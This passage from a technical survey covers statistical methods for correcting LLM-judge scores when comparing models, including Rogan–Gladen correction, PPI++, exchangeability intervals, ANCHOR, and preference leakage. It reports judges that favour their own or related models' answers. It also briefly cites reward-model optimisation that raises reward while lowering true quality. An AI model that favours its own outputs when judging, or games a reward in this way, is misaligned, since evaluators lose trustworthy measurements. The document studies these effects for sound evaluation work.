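A judge's errors on answers to held-out prompts are a fair guide to its errors on new answers from the same model. But evaluators often have labels for only one of the two models. A company may have 1,000 graded answers from model B, the chatbot it already runs, and none from model A, its possible replacement. Cross-fitting on B's answers correctly measures the judge's average error on B, but it gives no information about the judge's error on A.

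Suppose the judge overrates A's answers by 0.06 on average and B's by 0.02. The labels for B give a correction of −0.02. If the evaluator applies it to both models, it cancels in the difference, and A's lead remains 0.04 too high, just as in the raw judge scores. Ten times as many labels for B would make the correction more precise but wouldn't change the lead. The bias remains because A's answers and B's answers are different populations, and the judge errs differently on each. This can occur even if the judge never trained on a label, in which case there is no overfitting for sample splitting to remove. Reusing B's labels to correct A's scores is valid only under transport, the condition that a correction learned on one model's outputs is also right on average for another's.

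### Dividing by Youden's J

The Rogan–Gladen correction works from error rates and can use B's labels in a way that doesn't cancel. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues adapted it to judges that mark answers right or wrong. It solves the earlier formula for a model's average judge score, $p = Ja + (1 - q_0)$, for the true accuracy $a$:

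$$\hat a = \frac{p + \hat q_0 - 1}{\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1}.$$

The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The denominator is Youden's J. If the evaluator uses the same error rates for both models, A's estimated lead is $(p_A - p_B)/\hat J$. For the earlier judge, with $q_1 = 0.9$, $q_0 = 0.7$ and a J of 0.6, dividing by J turns the judged lead of 3 points back into 5.

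Dividing by J also magnifies the noise. With $N$ judged answers, and labels for $m_1$ right answers and $m_0$ wrong ones, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{(1-a)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{a^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

The Rogan–Gladen method assumes invariance, meaning that the judge accepts right answers at the same rate in the labelled data as in the data being evaluated, and likewise for wrong answers. If so, the labelled answers don't need to have the same accuracy as the others. Basic prediction-powered inference lacks this advantage. For example, the judge above gives a model that is right half the time an average score of 0.60. If the labels come from a model with an accuracy of 0.75, the judge's two kinds of error cancel out, so the average gap between its scores and the labels is zero and prediction-powered inference leaves the estimate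 at 0.60. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct value, $(0.60 - 0.30)/0.6 = 0.50$.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* confirmed this advantage on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The researchers varied the share of labelled comparisons won by the first answer from 0.30 to 0.70, while the share in the test data stayed near 0.51. The bias of the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed below 0.007, but the bias of their own calibration map ranged from −0.14 to +0.14. When the shares matched, the map's intervals were about a ninth as wide as Rogan–Gladen's.

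Lee and colleagues justify invariance on the grounds that evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both datasets. But the same judge can still treat two models' answers differently, and they acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could break the assumption. Their test on real data couldn't reveal such a failure because, for each of six models on Chatbot Arena, they estimated the judge's error rates from a random tenth of that model's own comparisons. The 95% intervals covered the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, which is good evidence for the formula when each model has its own labels, but little evidence for using one model's labels to correct another's scores.

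### What happens when the error rates differ

Let superscripts mark the judge's error rates on each model's answers. The judge's average score for A is $a_A q_1^A + (1-a_A)(1-q_0^A)$. If it treated A's answers as it treats B's, the average would be $a_A q_1^B + (1-a_A)(1-q_0^B)$. The difference between the two is

$$\delta = a_A\,(q_1^A - q_1^B) - (1-a_A)\,(q_0^A - q_0^B).$$

This is the judge's favouritism towards A, the extra score A gets compared with equally good answers from B. Rogan–Gladen with B's error rates would turn the second average into exactly $a_A$. The evaluator uses the first average instead, so the estimate of A's accuracy is off by $\delta/J_B$. The estimate for B has no such error because B has its own labels, so the estimated lead is off by the same amount.

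The raw judged lead has an expected value of $J_B\theta + \delta$, so the two errors are

$$\text{raw: } \delta - (1-J_B)\,\theta, \qquad\qquad \text{corrected with B's rates: } \frac{\delta}{J_B}.$$

The correction removes the shrinkage of the true lead but magnifies the favouritism. Suppose A is right 70% of the time and the judge accepts 35% of A's wrong answers, compared with 30% of B's. Then $\delta$ is 0.015, and with $J_B = 0.6$ the corrected lead is 0.025 too high. If A's true lead is 0.20, the correction is a clear improvement, because the raw scores understate the lead by 0.065. If the true lead is 0.05, the raw scores understate it by only 0.005, so the correction increases the error. Evaluators most need reliable intervals when models are close in quality.

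The interval doesn't allow for this error. With a standard error of 0.02, a bias of 0.025 reduces the coverage of a 95% interval to 76%. If the evaluator collects enough data to halve the standard error, coverage falls to 29%.

Switching to another estimator of this kind doesn't help. Fiedler considers PPI++ with labels borrowed from a model C, which estimates A's accuracy as

$$\bar Y_C + \lambda\,(p_A - p_C).$$

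Even with identical error rates, the expected value is $a_C + \lambda J (a_A - a_C)$, which equals $a_A$ for every pair of models only if $\lambda = 1/J$. With that weight, the formula is algebraically the same as Rogan–Gladen. As the judge gets worse, the best weight with A's own labels shrinks towards zero, but with borrowed labels the weight has to grow, reaching 10 for a nearly useless judge with $J = 0.1$.

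### Four subjects with known answers

Fiedler simulated comparisons with a true difference of 5 points. In one set, J was fixed at 0.3 for one model and increased for the other. The bias of the shared correction grew with the gap between the two J values, and once the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than the raw judge scores. PPI++ with each model's own labels kept coverage close to 95%. In another set, the J values were only 0.05 apart, but the shared correction's coverage was still too low when J was moderate.

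Fiedler also compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key supplies the truth. The judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right option. A random third of the questions in each subject supplied the labels, and the rest formed the test set. The shared Rogan–Gladen correction used labels for Qwen only, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma a challenger. PPI++ used the same number of labels, divided between the two models. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's estimated lead and the 95% intervals were as follows:

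| Subject | True lead | Gemma's J minus Qwen's | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +0.003 | −0.119 [−0.253, 0.016] | −0.089 [−0.156, −0.030] | −0.009 [−0.084, 0.059] |
| Biology | +0.048 | −0.289 [−0.456, −0.125] | −0.330 [−0.493, −0.194] | +0.149 [0.059, 0.237] |
| Law | +0.026 | −0.042 [−0.152, 0.071] | +0.126 [−0.071, 0.374] | +0.011 [−0.077, 0.103] |
| Engineering | +0.012 | −0.104 [−0.245, 0.038] | +0.208 [0.122, 0.319] | +0.044 [−0.049, 0.133] |

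In biology, Gemma was better by about 5 points, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The raw judge scores also put Gemma behind, by 12.7 points, so the correction more than doubled the error. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. With the measured rates, the formula gives a $\delta$ of about −0.17. At a J of 0.38, this predicts an error of −0.46 in Gemma's estimated accuracy, and the actual error was −0.52. Qwen's estimate was also 0.14 too low, by chance, which offset part of Gemma's error in the comparison.

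Using Gemma's own error rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula removed the false confidence, but Gemma's J was only 0.09, so the interval ran from −0.635 to 0.528.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model and the difference in J, with intervals. In biology, both would have been clear warning signs. In math and engineering, the interval for the difference includes zero, yet the shared correction gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Fiedler treats a small difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing labels, and the formula for $\delta$ shows how misleading a small difference can be. If a judge's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points higher for A's answers than for the other model's, among both right and wrong answers, J is identical for the two models and $\delta$ is 0.10. General leniency towards one model's style, surely a common judge bias, doesn't affect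 J.

Something close to this happened in engineering. The judge accepted 70.5% of Gemma's right answers and 65.0% of Qwen's. It also accepted 36.3% of Gemma's wrong answers, but only 20.4% of Qwen's. The formula gives a $\delta$ of 0.12 and predicts that the correction will overstate Gemma's accuracy by about 0.26. The actual overstatement was 0.22. An evaluator checking whether labels can be shared should therefore estimate $\delta$, or at least compare the sensitivities and specificities separately.

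### Why an unbiased estimator missed

PPI++ with each model's own labels should be unbiased, but its biology interval of [0.059, 0.237] lies above the true lead of 0.048. With twice as many labels, the estimate was 0.142 and the interval was [0.090, 0.195], which missed the true lead by more. A poor judge should do little harm here because PPI++ gives it little weight, though Fiedler takes these misses as a warning about every estimator when the judge is poor.

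The labelled questions are a likelier cause. Fiedler's published error rates and sample sizes imply that Gemma got 193 of the 239 labelled questions right and Qwen 163, a lead of 0.126 on the labels alone. On the 478 test questions, the lead was 0.048. The random draw favoured Gemma, and the judge was too weak to correct much of that.

Fiedler also checked the interval against a noisy benchmark, the lead on the test questions. Those questions are only a sample from the wider population the interval is meant for. If the judge adds almost nothing, a valid 95% interval based on 239 questions will contain the lead on 478 others only about 89% of the time. Over all 717 questions, Gemma led by about 0.074, which is inside the first interval but outside the second.

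With two judges and two label budgets, PPI++ missed the biology lead in three of four cases. The three misses aren't independent, because all four cases used the same labelled third. Fiedler's bootstrap resampled questions within that one split of the data, so its results don't reflect how a different split would have changed the outcome. A single split can show that a miss is possible, but measuring coverage takes many. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 random splits of Chatbot Arena votes and found that PPI++ had about the intended coverage.

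The shared correction failed because the judge's sensitivity was 24 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen, with an interval from 18 to 31 points. With a gap that large, almost any other random split would also have produced a large error in the same direction.

### New versions of the same agent

Successive versions of one product should resemble each other more than Gemma resembles Qwen, so sharing labels between them might be safer. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this on coding agents. Li used SWE-bench Verified, where an agent tries to fix a real software issue and is graded by the project's tests. Language models judged the patches (proposed code changes) for 250 issues from 35 public submissions that ran on the same simple agent software, mini-SWE-agent. The judges saw the issue and the patch but not the tests. Before collecting any verdicts for the main analysis,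 Li chose 20 pairs of older and newer versions, most of them model upgrades such as Claude Opus 4 to 4.5. With three judges, the 20 pairs gave 60 comparisons.

For each comparison, Li used test results as labels to estimate the judge's error rates on the old version's patches, then used those rates to correct the new version's score. The correction raised the average error in the difference between versions from 3.8 points to 19.5 and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

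| Judge | Failed patches accepted (median over agents) | Average error, raw scores | Average error, old version's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

Some of this increase would occur even with an impartial judge, because dividing by J magnifies noise and the raw scores of similar versions have little shrinkage to correct. To measure how much, Li simulated judges whose verdicts depended on the task and the test result but not on the version. The correction multiplied these judges' average error by 1.7, and by no more than 2.1 in 95% of simulations. It multiplied the real judges' errors by 5.2.

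The rest fits the formula for $\delta/J$. The judges favoured newer versions by an average of 6.8 points, and their median J on these pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38. Dividing 6.8 by those values gives errors of 18 to 36 points. The actual average was near the bottom of this range, perhaps because Li cut off corrected success rates at 0% and 100%, which affected 35% of comparisons. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable before finishing. On the patches that all four had judged, its average error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points, so the increase in error depends heavily on the judge.

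The raw scores had smaller errors but weren't reliable enough for release decisions either. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge-only interval showed an improvement that the test results did not establish, and in three others it missed an improvement that the tests did establish. For one change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a high-effort configuration, the tested success rate changed by −0.4 points (interval −5.2 to 4.4), but GPT-5 mini estimated an improvement of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol estimated 9.6, both with intervals that excluded zero. Some of the eight upgrades may still have helped, since six also had positive estimates in the tests. The impartial simulated judges disagreed with the tests even more often, in about a third of comparisons, presumably because they underestimate real improvements so much that they are no longer significant.

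The tests are also imperfect. A separate model, shown the maintainers' own fix, reviewed a sample of patches that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, and it disputed 23% of the failures. If the tests wrongly failed patches from newer versions more often, that would explain some of the apparent favouritism. Li found no link between how often the reviewer disputed a failure and how capable the agent was, but the reviewer was also a language model and could make the same mistakes as the judges.

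A second dataset, τ-bench, shows how differences in agents' behavior can lead to differences in judge error. Its agents handle simulated customer-service requests, and a program checks whether the final state of the database is right. On retail tasks, GPT-4o did 9 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by this check, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1. Under the written policy, agents could not call a tool and message the customer in the same turn. In successful retail conversations, Claude broke this rule 7.4 times on average and GPT-4o 0.5 times. The judge cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's.

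The judge was arguably right to enforce the policy, and an evaluator who cares about the policy should change the reference score. But if the database check is the target, an evaluator can't use labels on GPT-4o's conversations to learn how the judge treats a behavior that GPT-4o rarely shows. On the retail tasks, correcting one agent's score with the judge's error rates on the other agent gave an average error of 46 points.

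### Auditing the average gap

*Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes testing transport directly. The evaluator fits a calibration map $f$ on one model's answers and obtains a few reference labels for each other model. The average of $Y - f$, the label minus the calibrated score, estimates the error in that other model's calibrated average. If it differs significantly from zero, the evaluator either recalibrates with that model's own labels or declines to report its score. Unlike a comparison of J values, this test detects general leniency, and it also works for graded scores. A model can pass even if the judge treats its answers quite differently from the first model's, since errors on different kinds of answers may cancel.

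*Causal Judge Evaluation* fitted the map on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and audited the other four configurations from its Chatbot Arena experiment. The three ordinary configurations passed, but the deliberately unhelpful one had an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The map was based on ordinary answers, and deliberately confusing answers with the same high judge scores were much worse.

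The audit also found a less artificial failure. GPT-4o-mini overrated its own solutions to programming problems from MBPP, a benchmark with tests for each problem, by an average of 6.5 points (mean residual −0.065, p = 0.006). The researchers warn that calibration alone can't fix self-preference. That is true if the calibration labels are for other models' code, but labels for GPT-4o-mini's own code would remove this average error like any other.

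Auditing each model separately can mislead an evaluator who wants to compare them. If the map overrates A and B by 0.03 each, both may fail the audit even though A's estimated lead over B is correct. If it overrates A by 0.02 and underrates B by 0.02, both may pass even though the estimated lead is 0.04 too high. The evaluator should instead test the difference between the two models' residuals on items where both answers have labels. But the average of that difference is the correction term from the paired estimator, so an evaluator who has those labels could add the correction to the estimate and report an interval that includes its uncertainty.

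### What 50 to 200 labels can detect

The researchers suggest about 50 to 200 audit labels per model. With $n$ labels, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of about $2.8\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the residuals' standard deviation. The values of $s$ below are illustrative.

| What the evaluator audits | $s$ | 50 labelled items | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
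| One model, graded quality from 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| One model, right or wrong | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Difference between two models, right or wrong | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Fifty labels are plenty to detect an error like −0.31. For an error the size of GPT-4o-mini's self-preference, with right-or-wrong grading, 50 labels would give a 21% chance of detection and 200 labels a 63% chance. In a comparison, 200 labelled pairs would give about a 20% chance of detecting an error of 0.04 in the lead, and an 80% chance would take about 1,200 pairs.

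Passing the audit therefore doesn't make the interval valid. If the shared correction leaves an error of 0.04 in the estimated lead and the standard error is 0.02, the 95% interval covers the true lead only about 48% of the time, yet most of these intervals pass the audit. An evaluator who needs to rule out errors above some limit should check whether the audit's confidence interval for the error lies within that limit, which is a much stricter test than failing to find a significant error.

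*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* found a similar result for maps carried from one type of task to another. Its formal test rejects a map only when the data show that the map's calibration error on the new task exceeds a set tolerance. Even with 1,024 labels, the test had a power of only 0.13. Refitting a simple map with just 16 labels from the new task gave a harm rate of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for a map fitted on the old task. The test relies on cautious worst-case bounds, so an ordinary test of the average residual would have more power. Still, the result suggests that a few labels are more useful for correcting a map than for certifying it.

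### When sharing labels is worth the risk

Using one model's labels to correct the judge on both models saves many labels when the judge's error rates are the same for both. In an example with 2,000 items, the true lead is 0.05, the judge's J is 0.6, and the judged difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 200 labels on B's answers alone, the shared Rogan–Gladen correction has a standard error of about 0.019. If the true difference also has a standard deviation of 0.5, using the 200 labels on 100 pairs with PPI++ gives a standard error of about 0.041. PPI++ would need roughly 490 pairs, or nearly five times as many labels, to match the shared correction. B's labels may also already exist, in which case the shared correction needs no new ones.

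The shared estimate can tolerate some favouritism if the evaluator only needs a point estimate. In this example, its typical error stays below that of PPI++ until the judge favours one model by about 2 points. The interval tolerates much less. Its coverage drops below 90% once the favouritism passes about 0.75 points, and is below 60% at 2 points. Detecting favouritism of 0.75 points would take more than 17,000 labelled answers from A, so evaluators who use a shared interval rely on an assumption they can't realistically check as precisely as the interval requires.

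Sharing is easiest to defend when there is reason to expect equal error rates, as with two runs of the same model with different random seeds, or when the models' scores are so far apart that an error of a few points doesn't matter. For other cases, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. This helps if the judge treats the models differently only because of features the evaluator has recorded. On τ-bench, it would have helped only if someone had already counted the turns that broke the rule.

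An evaluator who can label some of A's answers can still use B's old labels, and labels from any other model, to train the judge or its calibration map. The evaluator then computes the paired, out-of-fold correction from new labels for both models, so the old labels affect only the width of the interval. This works no matter how much the older models differ from A.

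## New models without labels and models trained with the judge

A judge can score a new model the day it is released, but human ratings may take weeks. The evaluator may already have full human results for dozens of older models. Reusing one older model's labels for the new model works only if the judge makes the same errors on both. A weaker assumption is that the judge's error on the new model is a draw from the same population as its errors on the older models.

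### Treating past models as a sample

Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, build confidence intervals on that weaker assumption. A "task" in their sense is a whole evaluation, such as estimating one model's win rate. For past model $j$, let $\Delta_j$ be the human result minus the judge's result. If the $T$ past evaluations and the new one are exchangeable, the new model's gap is equally likely to take any place when we sort all $T+1$ gaps. The algorithm also allows for noise in the estimates, so it has three error probabilities:

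1. From the new model's judge scores, compute an interval $[\tilde L, \tilde U]$ for its average judge score, with error probability $\alpha_1$.
2. For each past model, compute an interval for $\Delta_j$ from its human and judge results, with error probability $\alpha_2$.
3. Sort the lower ends of these $T$ intervals and take the one in position $\lfloor (T+1)\alpha_3/2 \rfloor$. Sort the upper ends and take the one in position $\lceil (T+1)(1-\alpha_3/2) \rceil$. Call them $\hat\Delta^L$ and $\hat\Delta^U$.
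4. Report $[\tilde L + \hat\Delta^L,\ \tilde U + \hat\Delta^U]$.

The final interval can miss only if at least one of the first three steps fails. The new model's average judge score may lie outside $[\tilde L, \tilde U]$, the interval that human labels would have given for the new model's gap may miss that gap, or that interval may extend beyond $[\hat\Delta^L, \hat\Delta^U]$. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their chances, so coverage is at least $1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2 - \alpha_3$ however biased the judge is.

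The procedure is simpler if the evaluator only wants to predict the result human raters would give on one particular sample of answers. The past gaps are then known exactly, so steps 1 and 2 are unnecessary and the whole error probability $\alpha$ is used for the ranking. If no two gaps are equal, coverage is between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+2/(T+1)$.

Suppose 19 past gaps run from −6 to +4 percentage points and the judge gives a new model a win rate of 62%. For a 90% interval, the simpler version uses the gaps at positions 1 and 19, the smallest and largest. Adding these to 62% gives an interval of 56% to 66%. The new gap is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions relative to the past gaps, and it is outside the interval only if it is the lowest or the highest, so the coverage is exactly 90%. The interval is centred on 61% because the judge has tended to overrate past models.

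For a 95% interval, the lower position would be 0, so the interval would have no lower limit. A finite 95% interval requires at least 39 past models. The full algorithm, which covers the population win rate, needs even more because it splits its error probability three ways. With 19 models, $\alpha_3$ must be at least 0.10, so setting $\alpha_1$ to 0.01 and $\alpha_2$ to 0.04 guarantees only 85% coverage. If each past gap has a standard error of 1 point and the new judge average has one of 0.5, the interval runs from about 53% to 69%.

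### The test on 73 Arena models

Tan and Zrnic tried both versions on 280,737 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with a human vote and a verdict from a reward model that Arena had trained to predict such votes. They treated each of 73 models in turn as the new one and used the others as its history. They also estimated Bradley–Terry strength scores for 30 recent models. The difference between two models' scores is the log-odds that one beats the other. All the intervals were meant to have 90% coverage.

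| Target | Coverage, naive | Coverage, past gaps | Median width, past gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, full algorithm | 19% | 100% | 0.067 |
| Win rate on the sampled votes | not given | 91.8% | 0.032 |
| Bradley–Terry score on the sampled votes | 73% | 93.3% | 0.15 |

The naive intervals were clearly far too narrow. But the coverage rates of 91.8% and 93.3% are weak evidence for exchangeability, because they follow from arithmetic alone. When each of 73 models is treated in turn as the new one, the simpler method always misses the three with the lowest gaps and the three with the highest, which leaves 67 of 73, or 91.8%. With 30 models, it misses one at each end, which leaves 28 of 30, or 93.3%. If the judge's bias had grown steadily with every release, the coverage would have been the same, and the newest model would have been among those missed.

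A fairer test would use only models released before the one in question. Tan and Zrnic ran this kind of test on opinion surveys, using a language model to simulate the respondents. Intervals based on GPT-3.5's errors on 33 average ratings from 2016, with nominal coverage of 85%, contained 97% of the corresponding ratings from 2020, while the naive intervals contained 3%. In a second survey, intervals based on the ten earliest dates covered all eight results from the two latest dates. These results are encouraging, but the 2020 survey repeated the 2016 questions, and a new AI model has no such counterpart among the old ones.

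### Newer models are usually stronger

A judge's gap can change with a model's accuracy even if the judge treats every model alike. For the judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the gap for a model with accuracy $a$ is

$$a - (0.6a + 0.3) = 0.4a - 0.3.$$

Past models with accuracies from 50% to 80% therefore have gaps from −10 to +2 points. A new model with an accuracy of 90% gets an average judge score of 84%. An interval based on the range of past gaps runs from 74% to 86%, which excludes the true accuracy. The Rogan–Gladen correction would recover 90% exactly. Assuming that the gaps are exchangeable allows the judge's error rates to vary, but it also requires the new model's accuracy to be drawn from the same population as the past models' accuracies.

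Error rates seem to change with capability too. Li had language models judge patches from 35 coding agents. After allowing for differences between issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the other half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and its rate of false acceptance averaged 0.82 over three judges. It was 0.94 in a follow-up on the same issues with eight configurations of a different agent program, OpenHands. The correlation was also positive for all 15 evaluators in a separate dataset of only four web agents. These results don't prove that capability causes the errors, but they are a reason to doubt that a stronger new model can be treated as a random draw from a population of weaker ones.

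Tan and Zrnic derive a penalty for such failures. They imagine swapping the new model's gap interval with that of past model $i$ and measure how much the joint distribution of the gap endpoints changes. Their measure is the total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the largest change in the probability of any event. Coverage is then at least

$$1 - (\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3) - (\varepsilon_L + \varepsilon_U), \qquad \varepsilon = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(V, V^{i}).$$

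Here $V$ is the list of endpoints, $V^i$ is the list after the swap, and the two penalties are for the lower and upper endpoints. The weights $w_i$, between 0 and 1, let the evaluator count recent or similar models more heavily. But if the weights add up to less than $2/\alpha_3 - 1$, the interval becomes infinite. At $\alpha_3 = 0.10$ the minimum sum is 19, so an evaluator with 19 past models must give each a weight of 1 to keep the interval finite. The evaluator also can't calculate the penalty without knowing how the new model's gap behaves, which the missing labels would have shown.

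Model families reduce the number of independent draws. Suppose the 19 past models come from four families, and the judge makes nearly the same error on every version within a family. If the new model comes from a fifth family, its gap has a 40% chance of being the lowest or highest of the five, so coverage falls from 90% to about 60%. Coverage is probably better for a new version in an old family, because its gap should resemble its predecessors'.

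Tan and Zrnic stress that their guarantee is for a randomly drawn evaluation, not for a particular model. An evaluator who computes an interval only for the new model with the highest judge score hasn't drawn at random, and that model is more likely than the others to be one the judge overrates.

### Comparing two new models

If neither A nor B has labels, the evaluator can subtract one interval from the other. In the example with 19 gaps, each interval extends 5 points from its centre, so the interval for A's lead extends 10 points, and the union bound guarantees only 80% coverage. The interval is wide because it does not account for errors the judge makes on both models, which cancel in the difference.

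To benefit from that cancellation, the evaluator has to collect gaps in the lead from past pairs, and the new pair must be exchangeable with them. If the evaluator picks pairs in a special way, such as comparing each release with its predecessor, the past pairs should be picked the same way, even if the models themselves are exchangeable. Pairs that share a model have related gaps, so 19 models provide only nine separate pairs, and the highest coverage an interval based on them can have is 80%.

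Li's 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents suggest how wide such intervals would be. Over the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judged improvement exceeded the tested one by 2.8 points on average, and the largest error was 11.6 points. With only 20 past pairs, a 90% interval must extend to the largest error in each direction. Half of the tested differences were smaller than 5 points, so for many upgrades such an interval would not show whether the newer agent is better.

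### Folds over items and folds over models

Ordinary cross-fitting leaves out items, which works because the prompts are alike and there can be hundreds of them. But it doesn't test the judge on a new model. To test that, the evaluator has to leave out all the answers from one model at a time, fit the judge or its calibration map on the other models, and measure the gap on the model left out.

The sample then consists of models rather than items, and there are few of them. Suppose the gaps are normally distributed across models with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 19 past models, a 90% interval for a new model extends about 5.3 points on each side. With a thousand, it still extends 4.9 points, because the new model's gap can differ from the average even when the average is known precisely. About 150 labels on the new model's answers would also give a margin of 5.3 points, if grading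 is right-or-wrong and the gaps across answers have a standard deviation of 0.40. Using these labels would require no assumption about past models, and more labels would narrow the interval further.

### Correcting for the features of an answer

The new model's answers do provide some information before anyone labels them. If the judge is known to favour long answers, the evaluator can measure their length and adjust. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* develops this idea in a method called ANCHOR. It assumes that the log-odds of a judge preferring model $i$'s answer to model $j$'s are

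$$c\,(\theta_i - \theta_j) + \psi(x_i) - \psi(x_j).$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is a model's Bradley–Terry score among human voters, and $c$ is the judge's sensitivity to differences in that score. The function $\psi$ is the judge's bias for an answer with features $x$, such as its length and formatting. ANCHOR first estimates the old models' scores from human votes, and then estimates each judge's $c$ and $\psi$ from its verdicts on those models. It then finds the score for the new model that best fits the judges' verdicts on it. An orthogonal correction with cross-fitting removes the first-order effect of errors in the earlier estimates.

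For example, a judge might pick the new model over an old one in 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If the new model's answers are longer, and a length difference of that size has added 0.20 to the judge's log-odds, the remaining 0.21 reflects quality. Dividing by a sensitivity of 0.8 gives a score difference of 0.26, which corresponds to a human win rate of about 56%.

The method depends on several assumptions:

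- The judge's sensitivity and bias function are the same for the new model as for the old ones.
- The old models' answers cover the range of features in the new model's answers. A judge's taste for very long answers can't be learned from short ones.
- The recorded features account for all of the judge's bias, with nothing left that is specific to a model.
- The bias in a comparison is the difference between a contribution from each answer.
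- Human votes follow the Bradley–Terry model.

In simulations that met these assumptions, coverage was close to 95% and the typical error was 0.095, compared with 0.177 for an estimate from 150 human comparisons involving the new model. The harder test used 20 models from Chatbot Arena and 12 features summarising the text of each answer. The researchers left out the human votes for one model at a time and estimated its score from seven judges. The typical error was 0.182, equivalent to about 4.5 percentage points of win rate between evenly matched models. Simply pooling human and judge votes gave a typical error of 0.287.

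But the nominal 95% intervals contained the human score for only 14 of the 20 models. Error in the human scores would lower the count only a little, because each model had over 2,000 human comparisons on average. The more likely cause is bias that the 12 features missed. On average, the intervals extended 0.184 on each side, almost exactly the typical error. If the errors were normally distributed, intervals of that width would contain the human score about 69% of the time, close to the observed 70%.

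ANCHOR's cross-fitting didn't prevent this, because its folds split up the comparisons rather than the models. The method also enlarges any bias specific to the new model when it divides by a sensitivity below 1, much as Rogan–Gladen does when it divides by Youden's J.

### Models trained on the judge's own answers

Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger model, and evaluators often use that same stronger model as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) tested whether this inflates the trained model's score. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each set of answers, producing one "student" per writer. The three writers then judged the students against one another on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

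For each student, the researchers averaged the win rates that the two judges gave it. They then calculated how far the win rate each judge gave its own student exceeded that student's average, as a percentage of the average. The leakage score for a pair of judges is the mean of these two percentages. If each student's average win rate is 50%, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins.

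| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score needs no human labels, so it can't show which judge is wrong. The low scores for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that these judges are impartial or favour similar answers. Style seems to explain part of the favouritism. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. The judges could hardly identify their own students' answers, although a small classifier trained for that purpose identified the student with 82% accuracy.

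The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students built on Mistral, the average scores were:

| Relationship or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from an older or newer series of the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
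| The student trained on the judge's preferences between answers | 5.2% |
| The student only saw four of the judge's answers in its prompt | −2.7% |

When the researchers mixed the judge's answers with other data, leakage rose with their share, and no safe threshold appeared.

Training on the judge's preferences is the closest of these to using the judge as a reward. The 5.2% comes from one fairly light round of training, so it is probably not an upper limit. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li cites earlier research in which optimising a model against a fixed reward model eventually lowered its true quality while the reward kept rising. Past gaps would be a poor guide to a model optimised this way, especially if the older models never trained with that judge.

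Judges can favour related models even without a known training link. In *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), five models answered 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark with known answers, and models then graded the answers without seeing the key. With simple prompts, Gemini overrated itself most, OpenAI's o-series models overrated one another, and Claude overrated every model. Four of the five answering models came first in at least one of the six graders' rankings.

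A stricter procedure, in which o3 checked each answer repeatedly in three stages, removed most of the average bias, largely because its errors cancelled. The published rates imply that 64 of about 500 answers were right and that the procedure accepted 71, of which only 22 were right. The errors might not cancel for a new model with a different mix of right and wrong answers.

Family bias also isn't universal. On web tasks graded by experts, Li found that a Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Most of the 14 comparisons within a family showed no clear difference. An evaluator therefore can't correct for family bias by subtracting a standard amount.

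### Labels on the new model's own answers

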